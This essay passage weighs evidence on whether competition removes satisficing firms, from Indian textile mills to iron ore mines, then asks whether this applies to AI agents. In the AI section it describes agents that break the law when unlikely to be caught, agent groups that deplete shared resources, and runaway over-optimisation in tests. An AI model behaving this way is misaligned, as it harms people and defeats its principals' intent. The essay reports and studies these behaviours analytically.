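A review by Klenow (2022) lists persistence among the main facts about productivity gaps, which suggests that the last row is closer to the truth than the first. Large gaps can evidently last a long time in real markets. It is harder to tell whether firms that don't maximize can last as well, because a firm can be inefficient for many other reasons.

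### Selection on profit

A business survives by making money, and efficiency is only one way to do that. Suppose two bakeries each spend $100 a day on flour, wages, ovens and rent. One bakes 120 loaves and sells them at $0.90, for a profit of $8. The other bakes only 100 but is next to a railway station, where it can charge $1.15, for a profit of $15. If both rents rise by $10 a day, the more efficient bakery closes and the other stays open.

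In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They found that markets select on profitability, and that a plant's survival depended more on demand for its product than on its efficiency. But efficiency mattered more than earlier research had suggested. Most earlier studies measured output in dollars, which understates efficient plants' advantage because they tend to charge less.

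Friedman claimed that markets leave only firms that maximize profit, so this finding doesn't count against his claim. It does mean that low efficiency is weak evidence that a firm isn't maximizing, since the bakery by the station, for example, may have searched hard for its location.

Markets can also select by growth. An efficient firm that can expand freely does so, cutting its price if necessary, until an extra dollar of inputs brings in no more revenue there than at its rivals. Firms would then differ in how much they produce from their inputs, but much less in how much revenue they earn from them. Hsieh and Klenow therefore treat large gaps in revenue per unit of input as evidence that something keeps efficient firms from growing or weak ones from shrinking.

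These gaps are wider in developing economies than in rich ones. The most efficient firms in developing economies also earn especially high revenue for their inputs, so those firms are probably too small. Klenow reports that American manufacturing was 2.3 times as productive as China's in 1998 and 2.6 times as productive as India's in 1994. If inputs had been as well distributed among firms as in the United States, China's productivity would have been 1.5 times as high and India's 1.4 times, closing about half of China's gap and a third of India's. The estimate depends on accurate accounts, because errors in recorded sales or costs make firms look more different than they are.

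### Scoring management

Poor management may explain part of the gap. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed a telephone survey in which interviewers ask factory managers how they monitor production, set targets, and promote and reward staff. The interviewers score each practice from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The managers don't know they are being scored, and the interviewers don't know how well the firm performs.

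Bloom and colleagues report that medium-sized American manufacturers averaged 3.33 for management and Indian ones 2.65, close to the scores for Brazil and China. India had many very badly run firms, which tended not to collect data about their own factories and set less effective targets. Higher scores were associated with higher productivity, profit and growth.

This correlation doesn't prove that low-scoring managers were making a mistake. In a country with low wages, for instance, repairing faulty products may be cheaper than preventing faults. Every firm might then have the practices that suit it best, and outside advice would only add costs. An experiment can test this by giving some firms the practices they lack.

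### The Indian textile trial

Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment with 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai that wove cotton cloth. The firms had typically been in business for about 20 years. The researchers randomly chose some of the firms' plants to get five months of free help from the consulting company Accenture. The consultants spent the first month looking for weaknesses in how each plant was run and the next four helping managers correct them. The comparison plants got only the first month.

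The advice covered factory operations, quality control, stocks of materials, staffing, planning and orders. Most of the firms lacked basic procedures that comparable factories in Europe, the United States and Japan had used for decades. Most of the new practices required no new equipment.

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues found that the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, the firms that got the help had also opened more plants. The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policy, puts the increase in annual profit at about $325,000. The help would have cost around $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months.

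The trial was small, and its firms were volunteers. Accenture contacted 66 firms, and only 17 agreed to give the consultants a day of senior managers' time each week. But the volunteers had almost the same management scores as the firms that declined, so they were probably not unusually badly managed to begin with. The results are strong evidence that these firms had been giving up a lot of profit.

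According to Bloom and colleagues, the main reason was that many owners had never come across the practices or didn't know what they were worth. This doesn't settle whether the owners were satisficers, because a maximizer can't adopt a method it has never heard of, and a satisficer with an acceptable profit has no reason to look for new methods, as in Winter's model.

Firms also failed to adopt profitable practices for reasons other than ignorance. Directors at several firms kept saying they meant to introduce them but hadn't found the time. Others disagreed about whether the changes would be profitable, or were too busy with family quarrels to decide. A single maximizer with the same information would have made the changes. But a firm with several directors may fail to maximize even if each of them wants to, so these delays aren't clear evidence of satisficing either.

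### Why rivals did not take over

The IGC (2011), a research centre that studies economic growth, explains in a summary of the trial why better-run mills didn't take customers from the others. The owning family held every senior post, so a firm could expand only as far as the family could supply managers. One of the best managed firms hadn't expanded because its owner had "no sons, no brothers". Owners feared that outsiders would steal, for example by buying yarn from friends at inflated prices and taking a share.

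As a result, the number of male relatives predicted a firm's size better than anything else the researchers measured. New competitors also had trouble entering, because the firms in the trial had average assets of $13 million and loans were hard to get. Heavy tariffs kept out foreign cloth. A badly run mill was therefore safe from well-run rivals at home, from new firms and from imports.

Competitors could still have copied the new practices. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years later and found that few practices had spread between firms, though many had spread between plants of the same firm (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The owners clearly thought the practices worth copying, but their competitors either didn't notice them or didn't act.

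The plants that received help later dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Managers most often blamed staff turnover and directors' lack of time. But the comparison plants had dropped practices too, and a World Bank account of the follow-up puts the remaining difference between the two groups at 19.7 percentage points. An earlier version of the study, by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), also reports a lasting difference in performance. After nine years, neither imitation nor the loss of customers had eliminated the gap created by five months of advice.

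### Owners who accept less

Firms may also stay open because their owners are content with less. In *Survival of the Fittest?* (1997), Javier Gimeno and colleagues studied 1,547 people who had started businesses in the United States. They argued that owners close a firm when its performance falls below a personal threshold, which depends on what they could earn elsewhere, how hard it would be to change occupation and how much they enjoy running a business. Two firms with the same results can therefore have different chances of surviving, and the data supported this.

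Suppose two shop owners are equally good at the work. Each earns $40,000 a year from their shop and would give up $10,000 of income to be their own boss. The first could earn $60,000 in a job, so they close the shop because it brings in less than $50,000. The second could earn only $35,000 elsewhere and will stay open as long as the shop brings in at least $25,000. The market therefore removes only one of the shops, even though neither owner is better at the work.

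Both owners in the example are maximizers, even though the threshold resembles an aspiration level. Each compares the shop with the best alternative and picks whichever is worth more. The study therefore shows that weak firms can last, but not that their owners satisfice. It also describes an owner's choice to quit, whereas a shop that can't pay its suppliers will close even if its owner is willing to live on very little.

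### Large firms that compete weakly

Size can protect a weak firm from selection. William Barnett (1997) studied American breweries and Pennsylvania telephone companies, and measured each company's competitive strength by how much it reduced other companies' chances of starting up and surviving. He found that large companies were likely to survive even when they were weak competitors.

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, which introduces a set of papers on how firms evolve, attributes this to institutional advantages that shield large organisations from failure. Small organisations lack this protection, so those that survive have to be good. For example, suppose an industry starts with equal numbers of strong and weak firms of each size, and they survive at these rates.

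| Firms | Strong firms that survive | Weak firms that survive | Strong firms among the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 51% |

Large firms survive more often than small ones, but nearly half of the large survivors are weak. As an industry consolidates into a few large firms, a capable newcomer may therefore find it easier to challenge them.

The same introduction describes two other ways that weak firms can outlast better ones. Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison simulated competition between organisations and found that a weaker strategy often survived if enough organisations adopted it early. In a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens, performance depends on both skill and luck. If luck tends to last and is occasionally extreme, the best results come mostly from lucky firms, and selection can then work against the most skilled.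 Both results are theoretical, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### Where competition works

Competition improves firms even where it removes few of them. Bloom and Van Reenen found in a 2007 survey of 732 firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany that bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son. Better managed firms were also more likely to survive.

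Such a survey can't show that competition causes good management, but a shock to the iron ore industry comes close to showing it. Mines around the Great Lakes had supplied local steelmakers for nearly a century without foreign competition. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago at much lower prices. James Schmitz (2005) found that output per worker in the American and Canadian mines doubled within a few years, after changing little over the previous decade. Most of the gain came from changes in working practices.

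The mines could evidently have done much better before, so they had a lot of slack. Their response fits Cyert and March's theory that firms look for improvements when results fall below target. Competition improved the mines without first replacing them with maximizers. But a satisficer that doubles its output per worker to survive a crisis has lost much of its restraint, at least until the crisis ends.

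Barnett's later work, which *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* also reviews, describes a longer contest of this kind, in which firms learn from competition and become stronger, forcing their rivals to learn in turn. Organisations with more exposure to competition performed better, but what they had learned could handicap them when conditions changed, as in a new market.

According to Syverson, more productive firms are also more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that researchers have studied. But this selection can be slow. Suppose an industry starts with 100 weak plants and 100 strong ones, 7% of the weak plants and 5% of the strong ones close each year, and no new plants open. After ten years, 48 weak plants and 60 strong ones remain. After 30 years, about a third of the surviving plants are still weak.

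Differences in growth speed up the shift of output away from weak plants. If both groups start with the same total output, and surviving strong plants grow by 2% a year while weak ones shrink by 2%, the weak plants produce about 35% of the output after ten years, although they are still 45% of the plants. This shift can raise an industry's productivity even if no plant improves. Suppose strong plants make 192 units from the same inputs that weak plants use to make 100, and each group has half of the inputs. If a tenth of all inputs moves from the weak plants to the strong ones, total output rises by about 6%. Syverson describes such shifts, including the opening and closing of plants, as a substantial part of overall productivity growth.

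### Whether selection has weakened

This process seems to have slowed in the United States. Ryan Decker and colleagues (2020) examined why American businesses now create and cut jobs at a lower rate than in earlier decades. They found that firms had become less responsive to changes in their productivity. The changes themselves had become more varied, so the decline could not be explained by firms having less need to grow or shrink. A business that pulled ahead of its rivals hired fewer extra workers than it once would have, and one that fell behind cut fewer jobs.

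This means being more productive brings less growth than it used to, so selection is weaker. But this finding doesn't show that inefficient firms have become safe from closure. Firms might also respond less to productivity for reasons unrelated to competition, such as higher costs of hiring and firing.

Part of the apparent decline may also come from worse data. Mark Bils, Peter Klenow and Cian Ruane (2021) studied how well American manufacturing distributed its inputs among plants between 1978 and 2013. Correcting for errors in reported revenue and inputs removed about two thirds of the severe deterioration in the raw figures. The case that selection has weakened is still reasonable, but the size of the change is uncertain.

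### How much room this leaves for satisficing

A low-productivity firm may be owned by a maximizer who can't get a loan, can't trust an outside manager or has never heard of a better method. A highly productive firm may also be a satisficer with demanding targets. Productivity gaps between firms show that markets allow satisficing, but they don't show how many firms satisfice.

Markets seem to leave weaker firms a lot of room to survive compared with what satisficing may cost them. In the earlier price example, where each quote cost 0.50, the satisficer paid about 0.8% more in total than a buyer with the best rule. The supermarkets that charged one price everywhere may have given up 1.6% of revenue. In a typical American industry, a plant at the 10th percentile of productivity needs nearly twice as many inputs as one at the 90th percentile to make the same output.

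A rough calculation shows how weakly closures might select against satisficers. Suppose the yearly chance of closing rises steadily from 5% for a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity to 7% for one at the 10th. Satisficing that made a firm 1% less productive would then raise its chance of closing by about 0.03 percentage points. That is roughly one extra closure a year for every 3,300 satisficing firms, which would be almost impossible to notice among the other closures.

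Some firms have much less slack than this average suggests. A 1% rise in costs removes about half the profit of a firm that keeps two cents of every dollar in sales. Weak selection across an industry gives little protection to a satisficer with margins that thin, or to one in a winner-takes-all market like the contract contest described earlier.

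## Whether the evidence from firms applies to AI systems

Nine years after consultants improved practices at some mills near Mumbai, few of the new practices had spread to other firms. By contrast, a company that runs AI agents can copy its best agent to every office in an afternoon. If satisficing lasts in firms because competition works slowly, it may not last in AI systems.

Research on firms suggests six reasons why satisficers survive, and they hold for AI systems to different degrees.

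| Why satisficing lasts in firms | Example | Does it hold for AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Search is costly | Property developers who looked at very few sites | Less each year, as computation gets cheaper |
| Good practice spreads slowly | Textile mills that didn't copy their neighbours | Hardly within a company, partly between companies |
| Firms live long | Weak plants that stay open for decades | Not for models, but customers can keep old instructions |
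| Market power creates slack | Supermarkets with one price for every store | Partly, for a few leading developers |
| Members disagree | Directors who were too busy quarrelling to decide | Not reliably, since groups of AI agents often take too much |
| The future is uncertain or the problem too large | Car dealers with few past sales to learn from | Mostly, though shared data and better methods help |

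### Cheaper search

The cost of search is changing fastest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They estimate that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

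Suppose an AI agent collects the price quotes in the earlier example, and the cost of a quote falls at the same rate, from 0.50 to about 0.04 in a year. The best threshold then falls from 86.3 to about 81.8.

| Years from now | Cost of a quote | Best threshold | Average number of quotes | Extra cost of keeping the threshold at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 86.3 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 81.8 | 23 | 3.4 |
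| 2 | 0.003 | 80.5 | 82 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 80.1 | 296 | 4.9 |

The satisficer incurs most of its loss in the first year. This loss can never exceed 5 per part, because it pays 85 on average and no part costs less than 80. But 5 is more than many firms earn on a part. A satisficer that lowers its aspiration level in time loses much less, though it then searches almost as hard as a maximizer.

A 13-fold annual fall in cost may be too high an estimate for a task like asking for prices, which is not a new skill. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the 4.7-fold rate, the threshold after a year would be 82.9. Estimates also vary between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold for one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold for another, which would put the threshold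 at 81.3 or 83.5.

Computation is also only part of the cost. A reader of the Epoch AI summary objected that finished work needs retries, checking and often a person's approval, and that these won't get cheaper at the same rate. If 0.10 of the original 0.50 pays for someone's time and doesn't change, the best threshold never falls below about 82.8. Another reader suspected that investors are subsidising users by covering AI companies' losses. If so, some of the fall in prices could reverse.

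Cheap search can make the buyer worse off. In the version of the example where parts priced below 81 fail and each failure costs 20, a buyer with a threshold of 81.8 gets a bad part 57% of the time. Counting failures, each part costs this buyer about 93.2, compared with 87.2 for the satisficer with a threshold of 90. A buyer would soon notice that more than half of its parts fail, but rarer failures, or ones that harm somebody else, could continue for longer.

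Mild designs get cheaper too. If costs fall 13-fold a year, then in under two years the hundred samples a simple quantilizer may need will cost what one sample costs now. The quantilizer will still cost a hundred times as much as a single sample, but a buyer may not care once the difference is a few cents.

### Copies, generations and measurements

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, makes the best-known case that selection on AI systems will be strict. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems meet them because developers build different models, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

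AI systems can also evolve faster than animals. A program can make a perfect copy of itself, while a human child takes around 20 years to raise and inherits only half of each parent's genes. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves thousands of times an hour, so millions of generations could pass in a human lifetime.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems with weak constraints. One company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, and another might tell its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. Suppose each job earns 100, and in one job out of 50 an illegal shortcut would earn another 50. The second agent then earns 1% more on average. The result also depends on enforcement. If a regulator catches one shortcut in ten and fines the company 1,000, the advantage disappears,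 because the average fine per shortcut is 100 and the shortcut earns only 50.

Small advantages matter sooner when generations are short. If a design grows 1% faster than its rivals in each generation and starts with 1% of the market, it needs about 460 generations to reach half the market. That takes about 460 years if a generation lasts a year, but about nine years if it lasts a week.

However, a generation has to be long enough to show which version is better. Suppose the profit on a job varies with a standard deviation of half its average. To distinguish a 1% advantage from luck, a company has to try each version on about 20,000 jobs. A small firm that gives each version 20 jobs a day would need almost three years, while a platform with a million jobs a day would need about an hour. In the earlier calculation for factories, being 1% less productive raised the yearly chance of closing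 by only about 0.03 percentage points. A large AI developer could detect a 1% difference within hours and withdraw the weaker version.

Outsiders also measure AI models constantly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks them by their combined score on a set of benchmarks and publishes each model's cost per task. It ranked Claude Fable 5 first in June 2026. By November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* already listed a test of Fable 5.2. A model that falls behind may lose its customers within months, while a badly run factory can stay open for decades.

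Still, customers can keep their instructions when a new model replaces an old one. A firm that told Fable 5 to accept the first quote at or below 90 can tell Fable 5.2 to do the same. Firms could therefore keep using AI agents to satisfice even if developers trained every model to maximize.

Copying between companies takes longer than copying within one. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep its advantage without improving its models. In Dutta and Radner's theory, even a delay of a few months is enough for cautious firms to outlast maximizers.

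### Who does the selecting

One objection to Hendrycks is that people decide which AI systems to build, buy and copy. Dogs descend from wolves, but most are gentle because people kept the gentle ones. The argument that AI models "reproduce" only by satisfying customers rests on the same objection.

Human choice isn't a complete safeguard, though. Breeders who wanted flat faces also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Developers who choose models by test scores will likewise get whatever traits happen to produce high scores. Hendrycks accepts that companies have some economic reasons to make models safer, but thinks the desire for better performance outweighs them. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

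Hendrycks's argument is weaker as a case for maximizers. By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Hendrycks lists deception and the pursuit of power among the traits that might help, but also usefulness to the user, so a cheap, reliable satisficer could spread because it is useful. An AI agent with weak constraints could also be a satisficer, because a shortcut may be the first acceptable option it finds.

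Selection also requires variation. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. If a handful of developers train all the leading models in similar ways, buyers can't select for a trait none of them has. This could protect satisficers if those developers built them, or keep them off the market if they didn't.

### Slack at a leading developer

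The same few developers might have enough slack to sell restrained systems. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic had about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of large public companies.

However, revenue per employee is a poor measure of slack for companies whose main expense is computers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A developer may be able to spend more than it earns for years, but only while investors are willing to cover the losses, so its slack is less secure than that of a supermarket chain that makes a steady profit.

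Anthropic used some of its slack in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from that month to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

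Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses almost half of that lead. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are also moving to safety work. A company with no slack could hardly take either step.

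But Anthropic doesn't seem to think it has slack for a long pause on its own. In June, it supported a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Amodei called for slower AI development in a September essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and asked Congress for rules in his November essay. A company that expected to lose nothing by slowing down would have less need for rules that bind its rivals.

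The delay is good evidence that competition doesn't determine every decision a leading developer makes. It is only indirect evidence about satisficers, because it changes when Anthropic trains a model and how well the company secures that model. The finished model might optimize just as strongly as it would have otherwise.

### Buyers who want a cheaper model

Customers may also choose a system that performs worse than the best one if it costs less. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored eight points below Sol and cost about 80% less per task.

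Based on Fable 5's June cost of $3.25 a task, Sol would cost about $1.10 and Luna about $0.22. Suppose using Fable 5 instead of Luna avoids one failure in every 20 tasks. The extra $3 a task is then worth paying only if a failure costs more than about $60. A firm that sorts routine emails would probably buy Luna, while one that prepares tax returns might pay for Fable 5.

Sales figures for each model would make these comparisons stronger evidence. Prices are weak evidence of what customers want, but they point the other way. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored six points lower. OpenAI evidently expected enough customers to pay for the better model. Roodman and Bye similarly suggest that costs fall fastest at first because companies can briefly charge a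 premium for a new level of performance.

Even strong sales of cheap models wouldn't show that customers want mild optimization. A firm that buys the cheapest adequate model is satisficing, but the model may still pursue its objective as hard as it can. A cheap AI agent can be a maximizer that searches badly, and an expensive one can be a satisficer that is very good at judging which options are acceptable.

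### Problems that stay hard

Cheaper computation helps little with problems whose computing requirements grow faster than costs fall. Suppose a delivery company can afford to check every possible route through 20 cities. If the same money buys 13 times as much computation each year as the year before, it will take about 41 years before the company can check every route through 50. But better algorithms can find the best route without checking most of the others, so problems too large for exhaustive search may still be solvable. A satisficer is safest from competition on problems for which nobody finds such an algorithm.

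A lack of data also limits what extra computation can do. The simple forecasting rule in the earlier example beat the elaborate one when a dealer had only 10 past sales, and faster computers would not give the dealer more of them. But an AI company that serves 100 such dealers could pool their 1,000 sales. If all the dealers have similar customers, the expected squared error, leaving out noise, would be 9.04 for the simple rule and 0.2 for the elaborate one. An AI company is therefore more likely than a single dealer to gain from elaborate forecasts, at least in ordinary times.

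Pooling doesn't help with events that no dealer has seen. If all 100 dealers use the same system, they will make the same mistake at the same time when the market changes. Hendrycks makes a similar point about farmers, who plant different kinds of seed so that a single disease won't destroy the whole crop. A firm with its own rough rule might survive a shock that ruins every user of the more accurate system.

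### Groups of AI agents

Quarrels between directors kept some of the Indian mills from adopting profitable changes. A single AI agent has no fellow directors to quarrel with, but firms may soon use many agents at once. At most, nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*.

Conflicting interests don't necessarily make groups of AI agents more restrained. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people and groups of language models harvested apples from shared trees that could regrow. The model groups used up everything within 250 steps, so the researchers ran the longest version only with people. The human groups kept their trees productive under almost all the disruptions the researchers introduced.

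Better design can help AI agents avoid depleting a resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested three agent designs in a simulated fishery over 120 rounds. One design kept its fish stock at full capacity until the final rounds, when there was no reason left to preserve it. The other two ran out of fish earlier. The restrained design also caught the most fish over the rounds when all three still had some, because a full stock regrows fastest.

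The same design failed sooner in harder settings. Half of its runs had ended by round 12 when the AI agents shared a pasture, and by round 28 when they had to limit pollution. The agents usually took almost exactly the sustainable amount, then took nearly everything in a single round. They seem to have mistakenly divided the whole stock among themselves instead of only the sustainable part. For example, if a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish and the remaining stock doubles each round up to that limit, five agents can each take 10 tonnes every round indefinitely. If they divide all 100 tonnes instead of the sustainable 50, they take 20 tonnes each and empty the lake.

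### AI agents that stop too early

Current AI agents often fail to maximize even when instructed to. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some AI agents bought meals and building work for customers and others represented the businesses. Each buyer had to find a business that met all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

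The buying agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of purchase, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the agents were "satisficing with the first acceptable offer". A business gained 10 to 30 times more from answering first than from having a better offer, which gives sellers a reason to invest in speed instead of quality.

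Giving the AI agents more choice made the results worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists led the AI agents to poorly matched businesses, whose early offers they then accepted. When given only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

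So cheaper search isn't automatically more effective. But these AI agents behaved like satisficers with a very low aspiration level. In the price example, a buyer who takes the first quote pays 100 on average, while the satisficer with a threshold of 90 pays 85. Customers would save money with an AI agent that searched longer, so developers have a strong reason to correct this behavior. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may already do better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that satisficing AI agents will last.

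### AI agents that don't stop

AI agents can also overshoot a target they should stay close to. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on simple tasks that lasted many steps. In one task, a model had to keep a number near its target despite random changes, much as a body regulates its temperature. Another task had two such numbers. After each step, the models received the current values and a reward, which fell if a value went too far above or below its target.

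*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, gives a fuller account and covers two models. Both largely succeeded when they had a single target. When they had two, they often did well at first but then pushed one number far beyond its target, and sometimes stopped attending to the other. One model increased the amount it consumed at every step. Once a model began to behave this way, it usually didn't recover.

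Another task rewarded the models for dividing their effort between two goals with diminishing returns. For example, if each goal is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, ten units of effort are worth about 4.5 when split evenly but only 3.2 when spent on one goal. Both models often chose one goal anyway. They did much better when the instructions mentioned the need for balance, but some runs still failed after a good start.

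Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the failures may occur because the models copy their own recent actions instead of following the instructions, or because they fall back on maximizing when a task is confusing. The failures came long before the models ran out of working memory, so a lack of space doesn't explain them. The tests used only two models and very artificial tasks, so they can't show how common the problem is in commercial products. They do suggest that a modest target in the instructions won't reliably make an AI agent a satisficer.

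This kind of maximizing lowered the models' rewards, so competition should discourage it. Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to keep about 100 items in stock and answer customers within an hour. If the agent orders 10,000 items and ignores the customers, the shop will look for a better one. If the agent keeps the stock at exactly 100 but answers customers too slowly, a shop that checks only its stock may renew the contract.
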